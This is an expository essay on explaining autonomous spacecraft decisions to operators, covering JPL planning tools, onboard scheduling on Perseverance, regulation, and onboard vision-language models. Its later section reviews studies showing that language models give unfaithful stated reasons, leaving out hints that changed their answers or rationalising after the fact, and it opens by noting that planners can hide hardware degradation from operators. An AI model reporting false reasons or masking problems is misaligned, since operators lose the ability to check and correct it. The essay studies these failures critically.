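Onboard software can hide a weak part by planning around it. If a battery holds less charge than it used to, the planner can drop a low-priority picture and finish everything else without raising an alarm. The operator sees a successful day and doesn't learn that the battery is getting worse. Reports should therefore include what the software had to compensate for, even when it met all its goals.

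For faults that the spacecraft handles alone, the 2021 study lists three things operators need explained: what triggered the fault response, what problem the software diagnosed, and how it reacted. In the wheel example, these might be a current 0.12 amperes too high, a suspected bearing fault and a lower speed limit on the wheel. Explaining each separately lets an operator accept that the current was too high but reject the diagnosis of a bearing fault. The 2023 paper adds the question of why the spacecraft carried out these tasks and not others.

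Operators may also need an explanation when a detector reports nothing. One case in the 2021 study is a detector that looks for plumes, jets of material that rise from Neptune's moon Triton. If it reports none, there may be no plumes, or its threshold may be too high. Sending all the pictures to Earth would settle the question but would take too much downlink, so Castano and colleagues propose that a program on the ground compare the possible causes using results from many passes.

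A simplified version shows how this works. Let $b$ be the probability, before any passes, that the detector can't see plumes at all. Let $p$ be the chance that a plume is visible on a given pass, and $d$ the chance that a working detector finds it. After $n$ passes without a detection, the probability that the detector is at fault is

$$P = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)(1-pd)^n}$$

With the invented values $b = 0.02$, $p = 0.3$ and $d = 0.9$, one empty pass raises the probability that the detector is faulty from 2 to 2.7 per cent. Ten empty passes raise it to 32 per cent, and 20 raise it to 92 per cent. The result depends heavily on $p$, which nobody knows well for Triton. If plumes are much rarer than scientists expect, the same calculation will give a high probability of a fault even when the detector is healthy, so a few pictures from the empty passes would still be worth sending.

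Castano and colleagues use a similar but more general method to estimate other facts that the spacecraft didn't send, such as a temperature between two readings. Operators need to see which values were measured and which were estimated by a model, because a smooth curve can easily hide the difference.

### A three-day trial with six people

The 2021 study also tested its proposed displays with six participants, who played operators and scientists on an imaginary mission to Neptune and Triton. Four came from JPL flight projects, and two belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. The displays were clickable mock-ups, which a researcher operated at the participants' request.

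On the first day, the participants learned that an earlier flyby had found an unexpected plume. They wrote a plan to photograph it again if the onboard detector confirmed it was still there. On the second day, they reviewed simulations of what the spacecraft might do, and on the third they analysed the results. The spacecraft had found and photographed the plume, but the researchers had also added a camera reset, which left time for only the less important of the two older targets.

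The participants worked out what had happened by comparing the telemetry with the simulations. The display grouped similar simulated outcomes, so they could look for the group that matched best. One spacecraft engineer noted that this would help when the detailed record of the planner's choices had not yet arrived. The closest group would suggest what the planner had chosen, and the record could confirm it later.

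Participants also wanted better predictions earlier. The detailed forecast, based on 10,000 simulated outcomes, showed a 2 per cent chance that all three observations would succeed. The scientists saw this only after they had discussed which observation to give up. One objected that a real team might argue about that choice for a month before learning that it had a chance of getting all three. Operators also suggested that the displays include past results and long-term trends.

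The participant who played the autonomy engineer, the specialist in the onboard software, relied almost entirely on simple displays: a timeline, short warning messages and a graph of resources such as power. The diagram of how tasks depended on each other got little use. The researchers suspect the diagram would matter more in a complicated plan, since this one was easy to follow.

An autonomy engineer, who knows both traditional operations and the onboard software and can translate between them, may be as important as the displays. The 2023 paper reports that early user studies went much better with one. A small satellite team may not be able to afford one, and its operators would then have to understand the alarms without that help.

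### Why the rover left an activity out

JPL has built a working tool, Crosscheck, for one of these questions. It identifies why a scheduling program couldn't fit in an activity that Perseverance's science planners requested (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020, *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*). The scheduler is ordinary software and not a trained network, so Crosscheck can examine its steps directly.

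The scheduler places activities in order of priority and never moves one it has placed. Crosscheck first looks for the point in the list where the missing activity stopped fitting. It reruns the scheduler with only the top half of the list, then with more or fewer activities depending on the result. Each rerun halves the range, so a list of 32 activities takes five reruns.

Crosscheck then looks for the smallest set of conflicting constraints. For each constraint, it calculates when the activity (drilling, for example) would be allowed.

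| Constraint | Allowed period |
|---|---|
| Science team's start and end times | 10:00–12:00 |
| Robotic arm free | 11:00–14:00 |
| No conflict with a radio session | 09:00–11:30 |

Each period is long enough on its own. The first overlaps the second for an hour and the third for an hour and a half. Drilling didn't fit because the arm and radio periods overlap for only 30 minutes. Moving an earlier arm activity would help, but extending the science team's hours would not.

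The number of combinations doubles with each added constraint, but in realistic plans Crosscheck never had to combine more than three constraints. With seven types of constraint, this means checking at most 63 combinations. If the problem is energy, there may be no single conflict, so the tool lists earlier activities by how much energy they used.

An explanation that points to changes the planner could make is more useful than a list of important inputs. The planner still has to judge which change is realistic. Agrawal and colleagues note that a team can often widen the hours allowed for an activity but can't remove its need for the robotic arm.

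Crosscheck runs on the ground, where it can rerun the scheduler quickly. Agrawal and colleagues conservatively estimate that the scheduler takes 60 seconds to run on the rover, so five reruns there could take five minutes of processor time that is needed for other tasks.

The developers tested the tool with science planners every week. The planners could usually tell what to change from the short notes alone. Terms such as "valid intervals" confused people without a background in scheduling, and some displays made sense only to people who knew the program worked in order of priority. This feedback is encouraging, but it is hard to compare with feedback on other tools because the paper doesn't report how many planners took part or how many mistakes they made.

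### Checking decisions that the rover made alone

Perseverance has also scheduled activities on board since October 2023. *Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports that by 29 January 2025 its planner had run 6,917 times over 429 Martian days, averaging about 16 runs a day and reaching 55 in one day. The planner can start an activity early if the previous one finishes ahead of time, or let the rover sleep to save energy.

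The rover sends a snapshot of the whole schedule, with the conditions at the start and end, because sending every step of every run would take too much downlink. If engineers want to know more, they run the flight code on the ground from the same starting conditions and record each step. This is the ground replay described in the previous section, and it is in regular use.

The team recorded six unexpected problems in flight, and none forced it back to the old way of working. Reich and Chien helped to develop and test the planner, so this is the developers' own assessment, but 429 days of use is far stronger evidence than a trial with mock-ups. It is unclear how much the explanations contributed, because operators may trust the planner mainly for having passed 182 test cases on the ground and three limited trials on Mars before it took over.

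### Better decisions or only more trust?

An explanation can make people more willing to accept an alarm without helping them to recognise a false one. Whether this improves their decisions depends on how often the alarms are right. Suppose that without explanations, operators accept 75 per cent of real alarms and 40 per cent of false ones. With explanations, they accept 90 per cent of real alarms and 70 per cent of false ones. The table uses these invented rates to count correct decisions on 100 alarms.

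| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 80 real alarms, 20 false | 72 | 78 |
| 20 real alarms, 80 false | 63 | 42 |

The same explanation improves decisions when the detector is reliable and makes them much worse when it is not. A study would miss this harm if it tested only a reliable detector, or measured only how much people said they trusted the system. Spaceflight is closer to the unreliable case because real faults are rare.

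Experiments with the general public have found similar effects. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues asked 3,800 people across several experiments to estimate apartment prices with a model's help. People who could see how the model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging reviews and answering law-school admission questions. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, and did not make the combined decisions more accurate.

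Neither group consisted of trained operators. A satellite controller knows what a reaction wheel does and may notice a poor explanation that a layperson would accept. But a tired controller with ten minutes of contact might do worse than either group. These results are a good reason to test explanations on operators, but they aren't enough to predict how operators would do.

The JPL trial was not such a test. Castano and colleagues conclude that operators could confidently interpret the spacecraft's decisions, but confidence does not establish accuracy, and no second group did the same tasks without the displays. The sample was only six people. Even if all six had worked independently and interpreted a decision correctly, the true failure rate could still be as high as 39 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. They worked as a team, so their results are even weaker evidence of how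 one person would do alone. The spacecraft and its decisions were also imaginary, and no flight computer produced the explanations.

A proper experiment would need more people than most missions employ. Researchers would need about 290 independent decisions in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement from 70 to 80 per cent correct decisions. Fifteen operators with 20 alarms each would provide 300, although one person's decisions are not fully independent of each other. Several control centres could share the work. Many of the alarms should be false and some of the explanations wrong, because operators have to be able to reject both.

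### What the rules require

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, regulates drones and other aircraft, but not satellites. Its guidance covers machine learning that assists people or works in a team with them. It separates explanations for people using a system in flight from those for developers and accident investigators. A drone's operator might get the five-word motor warning, while developers and investigators might get the recorded inputs, the model version and a full replay.

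It makes sense to give pilots and accident investigators separate explanations because they need different amounts of detail. A pilot can use a five-word message but not a list of 40 attribution scores. Investigators need more than the pilot's message to reconstruct a crash, including the system's inputs, and a team that designs only the pilot's display may not realize until after an accident that it didn't save them.

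In November 2025, EASA went further and proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The Czech civil aviation authority's notice, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025), gives the date as 10 November. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the agency invited comments for three months from people who work with crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes a proposal for general specifications whose subjects include explainability, technical robustness and human oversight. The proposal sorts systems by how much authority they have and also considers their effect on safety. A program that suggests a landing site would therefore face lighter requirements than one that lands the drone, if the safety risk were the same. A second proposal is meant to connect these specifications to existing aviation rules.

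EASA wrote the proposal in response to the EU's AI Act. The Act is binding law, but its requirements for high-risk systems apply to aviation through EASA's rules. Those requirements include automatic logs and enough transparency for users to interpret a system's output. Neither the proposal nor the earlier guidance has legal force.

The European Cooperation for Space Standardization, which writes common standards for European space projects, published a machine-learning handbook in 2024. The handbook only gives advice, unlike the organisation's standards, which bind a supplier when a contract includes them. A customer such as ESA could still make explanations a contract requirement.

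None of these documents creates a legal duty to compute explanations on the vehicle. The agency separates explanations by who reads them, and the computer that produces an explanation can be anywhere, as long as the explanation reaches its reader in time. A drone pilot's control station could compute the explanation for an alarm if the radio link delivered the inputs soon enough. If jamming broke the link, an explanation computed on the drone wouldn't reach the pilot either, so it would be more useful to save the inputs on the drone for the investigators.

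## Can an onboard language model explain its own decisions?

The reports in the previous section contain only what their designers chose in advance. A language model, a neural network trained to continue text, could instead answer in ordinary English whatever an operator asks. Some models also accept pictures, so an operator could ask why a satellite kept one image and skipped another. The answer would be easy to read, but it might not give the real reason.

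### NAVI-Orbital

Loft Orbital's satellite YAM-9 reached orbit on 28 November 2025, according to the company's *YAM-9* (2025). On 16 April 2026, the satellite ran NAVI-Orbital, a program developed by JPL and Loft Orbital. *NAVI-Orbital* (2026), a preprint by Delfa Victoria and colleagues, describes this as, to the team's knowledge, the first time a vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) had worked entirely on board.

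The program has three parts. A coordinator starts the other two and passes results between them. A detector classifies each image and writes a short description of it, and a dialogue agent answers operators' questions about the results. Google's Gemma 3 analyzes the images and writes the text.

To look for something new, operators upload a new prompt in plain English instead of new software. Because the prompt helps determine every decision, the satellite should log its exact wording. *Post-Launch Capability Expansion of Vision-Language Models via Prompting for On-Orbit Spacecraft Inspection* (2026) reports that rewording the prompt changed an unchanged model's results on 129 images of spacecraft. The model found large parts reliably but fine parts poorly.

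*A satellite just learned to find things on its own* (Fernholz, 2026) reports that the model ran on a Jetson AGX Orin, a commercial GPU module, and that the team had to trim software libraries and memory use to make it fit. NVIDIA sells the module with up to 64 GB of memory and power settings from 15 to 60 watts. The smallest Gemma 3 model that processes images has four billion parameters. Even at 4 bits each, they take up 2 GB, about eight times the working memory of Perseverance's main computer.

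In ground tests, NAVI-Orbital correctly classified 88.16 per cent of 7,960 aerial images. That figure doesn't measure whether its descriptions were right or whether the dialogue agent gave true reasons. By July 2026, the system had processed only two live captures in orbit, ScienceAlert reported. Even if it classified both correctly, its true accuracy on images taken in orbit could be as low as 22 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The team did not test prompts designed to mislead the model, and describes the work as a demonstration of feasibility, not robustness.

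### Slow answers and sudden shutdowns

Other teams have put language models on satellites. *Payload Operation using On-Board Vision Language Model* (Nevo, 2026) describes a compact model on the processor of a high-resolution imaging satellite. *Resuming Vision-Language Inference across Onboard Interruptions* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports running the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL 2B on two satellites in low orbit. A typical three-minute session processed only eight images, or one every 22.5 seconds.

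If an AGX Orin ran at that rate on its lowest power setting, each image would use about 340 joules. Capuano's ship detector used 0.135 joules per image, about 2,500 times less, although it does a much narrower job.

Heat was a more immediate problem. On Huang and colleagues' satellites, running the model warmed the computer's enclosure from 45 to 55 °C in 48 seconds, at which point the satellite cut the power. That is enough time to process about two images. A shutdown erases the intermediate results in working memory, so an unprotected model has to start again.

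Huang and colleagues' software, OrbitWeaver, saves some of those results to permanent storage and resumes from them. It finished the work up to 4.07 times as fast as the alternatives in tests on ground copies of the satellites' computers, with interruptions based on real telemetry. It also kept the model's progress through repeated shutdowns during a 72-hour deployment in orbit. An operator can therefore get a complete answer from a satellite that keeps switching its computer off, though possibly not during the same contact.

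Without a GPU, the answers come even more slowly. *Compressing Onboard Language Models for Space Robots under a Behavioral-Fidelity Requirement* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites ASTREA, an experiment on the outside of the International Space Station. Its 1.54-billion-parameter model ran on an ordinary processor and took from about 40 seconds to more than eight minutes to respond.

### Descriptions and reasons

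If a language model outputs "I classified this as a port because of the boats," anyone with the picture can check whether it shows boats, but the picture can't confirm that the network based its classification on them.

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. Suppose the model first gives a label $y$ for image $x$ and prompt $q$, then a reason $r$. The probability of the whole answer is

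$$P(y, r \mid x, q) = P(y \mid x, q)\;P(r \mid x, q, y)$$

The first factor doesn't contain $r$, so the reason did not affect the choice of label. The second factor is higher for text that usually follows such a label. After "a port because of the", the word "boats" is likely, whatever caused the network to output "port".

When an operator later asks a dialogue agent about a decision, the model runs a new computation to answer. If the satellite has discarded the activations from the original decision, the model has to process the image again or rely on the saved text. Either way, it constructs a reason after the decision has been made.

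Engineers can test a stated reason by covering the feature it names and running the model again. In an invented example, a model labels an image "port" with a probability of 0.92 and cites the boats as its reason. Covering the boats lowers the probability only to 0.90, but covering the quay lowers it to 0.35. The boats are in the image, so the description is correct, but the stated reason is unfaithful because the label depended mainly on the quay. This test takes one extra run for each feature named, far fewer than a full occlusion map needs, but it can't find important features missing from the explanation.

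Asking for the reason before the label is better, because the label can then depend on the written steps. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested for this dependence in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by cutting the steps short or inserting mistakes into them and checking whether the final answer changed. The answer depended heavily on the written steps in some tasks and very little in others.

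### Experiments on stated reasons

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) gives a clear example. The researchers traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as it added 36 and 59. One set of activations estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it had found the answer, the model described the school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. This is a good explanation of addition, but it doesn't match what the researchers saw in the network.

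Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested models' stated reasons on a larger scale in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor preferred one option, and selected the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer. Because the hint was known to have affected the answer, a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Unfaithful explanations also tended to be longer than faithful ones, so a detailed explanation is not more likely to be faithful.

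In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models, without giving hints, whether one thing was larger, later or longer than another, then asked again in a separate conversation with the order reversed. Some models consistently answered "yes" both ways and wrote a plausible argument each time, so at least one of those arguments has to be a rationalisation.

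| Model | Question pairs with this pattern |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended reasoning | 0.04% |

The two worst results came from small models, which is discouraging for satellites because their models have to be small. But size may not be the only factor. Lanham and colleagues found that on most tasks, larger models' answers depended less on their written reasoning. The two studies measure different things, since a model can follow its written steps closely and still contradict itself when a question is reversed.

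*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) provides the closest evidence for NAVI-Orbital. It tested models that read images by planting misleading cues in either the text or the pictures. The models' explanations rarely mentioned subtle cues in the pictures, even when they mentioned obvious ones in the text. On a satellite, such a cue might be the colour of the light or a misaligned colour band, and the explanation given to an operator would cite the boats instead.

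None of these experiments used satellite pictures or a flight computer. Newer models may do better, but Gemma 3 came out in March 2025, so it belongs to the same generation as several models in the table. Until someone plants known cues in satellite images and tests the onboard model's stated reasons against them, operators should treat those reasons as guesses.

Compression adds a further difficulty. Engineers usually shrink a language model before uploading it, and Deng and colleagues propose measuring how far this changes the probabilities for the next token. Their measure, the average KL divergence $K$, is zero if the original and compressed models agree everywhere. For a given text, the average probability $D$ that the two models would pick different next tokens, if their random choices were matched as closely as possible, has an upper limit:

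$$D \le \sqrt{K/2}$$

If $K$ is 0.02, the limit is 10 per cent. The two models might still give the same one-word label almost every time, but over 100 words they would have many chances to diverge, and one changed word can change the rest of the reason. Reproducing the satellite's answer on the ground therefore requires the exact prompt and any random numbers used to pick the tokens, in addition to the usual requirements for a replay.

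### The price of 100 words

A 100-word explanation in English is about 130 tokens, and the model has to run once to generate each token. Satlyt, a company that has put the text-only Gemma 3 1B on a satellite, reports speeds of about 23 and 25 tokens a second in Google DeepMind's *How Satlyt is building local AI for space with Gemma*. At those speeds, the explanation would take five to six seconds to generate after the model has read the question.

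The table compares this with other explanations. The times are estimated from speeds measured on different hardware, so only large differences between them are meaningful. The last column assumes a data rate of 10 bits per second, which a distant spacecraft in safe mode might achieve.

| Explanation | Extra computation | Computing time | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reason code | almost none | negligible | 4 bytes | 3 s |
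| CAM heatmap, 7 × 7 cells | a small sum | negligible | 49 bytes | 39 s |
| Occlusion map of a small ship detector, 196 patches | 196 passes | 11 s | 196 bytes | 2.6 min |
| 100 words from Gemma 3 1B | about 130 passes | 5–6 s | about 600 bytes | 8 min |
| Occlusion map of Qwen3-VL 2B, 196 patches | 196 reruns | over an hour | 196 bytes | 2.6 min |

All of these messages take half a second or less to send on an ordinary 9,600-bit-per-second link, so their size hardly matters. The computation needed to produce them differs more. A billion-parameter model needs roughly 130 billion multiplications to write a hundred words, about 400,000 times the estimate for a peephole.

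A satellite that already runs a large vision-language model can use it to write a reason for a decision in little time compared with making the decision. An attribution map is easier to check but takes more than an hour. If the reason names only a handful of features, covering just those would take a minute or two.

A satellite can also leave the decision to a small detector and use the language model only to write about it. *SAT-Edge-Agent* (2026) describes a system of this kind, tested on ground hardware. The detector took only 2–3 per cent of the total time, while the first word of text appeared after an average of 16.2 seconds in one set of tests and 28.8 seconds in another. Other programs act on the detector's structured output, and the text for operators is optional, so a slow or wrong sentence does not affect the satellite. This arrangement also makes clear to operators that the text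 is a second program's account of the detector's output, not the detector's own reasoning.

### Writing the report on the ground

Satlyt uses its onboard model to diagnose software errors from log files. In two examples with deliberately introduced faults, the model replaced about 1,320 bytes of logs each time with a diagnosis and recommended action, which took 469 bytes in one case and 464 in the other. Sending the shorter message saves about 0.7 seconds on a 9,600-bit-per-second link, but generating it takes around five seconds. As with attributions and telemetry readings, the original is more useful than the summary, so the satellite should send the log when files are this small.

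The language model can then run on the ground, where it can be much larger and has access to manuals and past alarms. The open-source *Telemetry Anomaly Detection Toolkit* lists two such functions as future work: SHAP scores for each channel and a report from Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model. The aim is to combine them and finish before the satellite's next pass.

A report like this can introduce errors even if every number in the evidence packet is right. In *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, Kasner and Dušek (2024) asked open models with about seven billion parameters to write short texts from structured data such as weather forecasts and phone specifications, though not telemetry. The results were fluent, but more than 80 per cent contained at least one factual error. Newer and larger models should do better, but a control centre would need to measure their error rate on its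 own data before relying on them.

Software can catch some of these errors by checking that every number in the report also appears in the packet. Errors in words are harder to catch. The decoded Delfi Twin packet listed loss of data as the reason the event ended, but in the thesis's description the event ended normally. Even if every number had matched, the operator would have believed that the battery had recovered.

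A template is safer than a language model for describing a single packet. A few lines of ordinary code can turn the packet's fields into "Battery 1.47 °C above expected, event ended by loss of data", and will do it the same way every time. A language model is more useful for work that a template can't do, such as finding similar events in ten years of operators' notes. Its report should link each statement to its source packet or note, so that an operator can check the important statements during the contact.

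Engineers can measure the errors before anyone relies on the reports. They can take real packets, change one field at a time (for example, from "loss of data" to "return to normal"), and check whether the matching sentence changes and the others keep their meaning. Since they set the fields, they know what each report should contain. A few hundred packets would be enough for a rough error rate.
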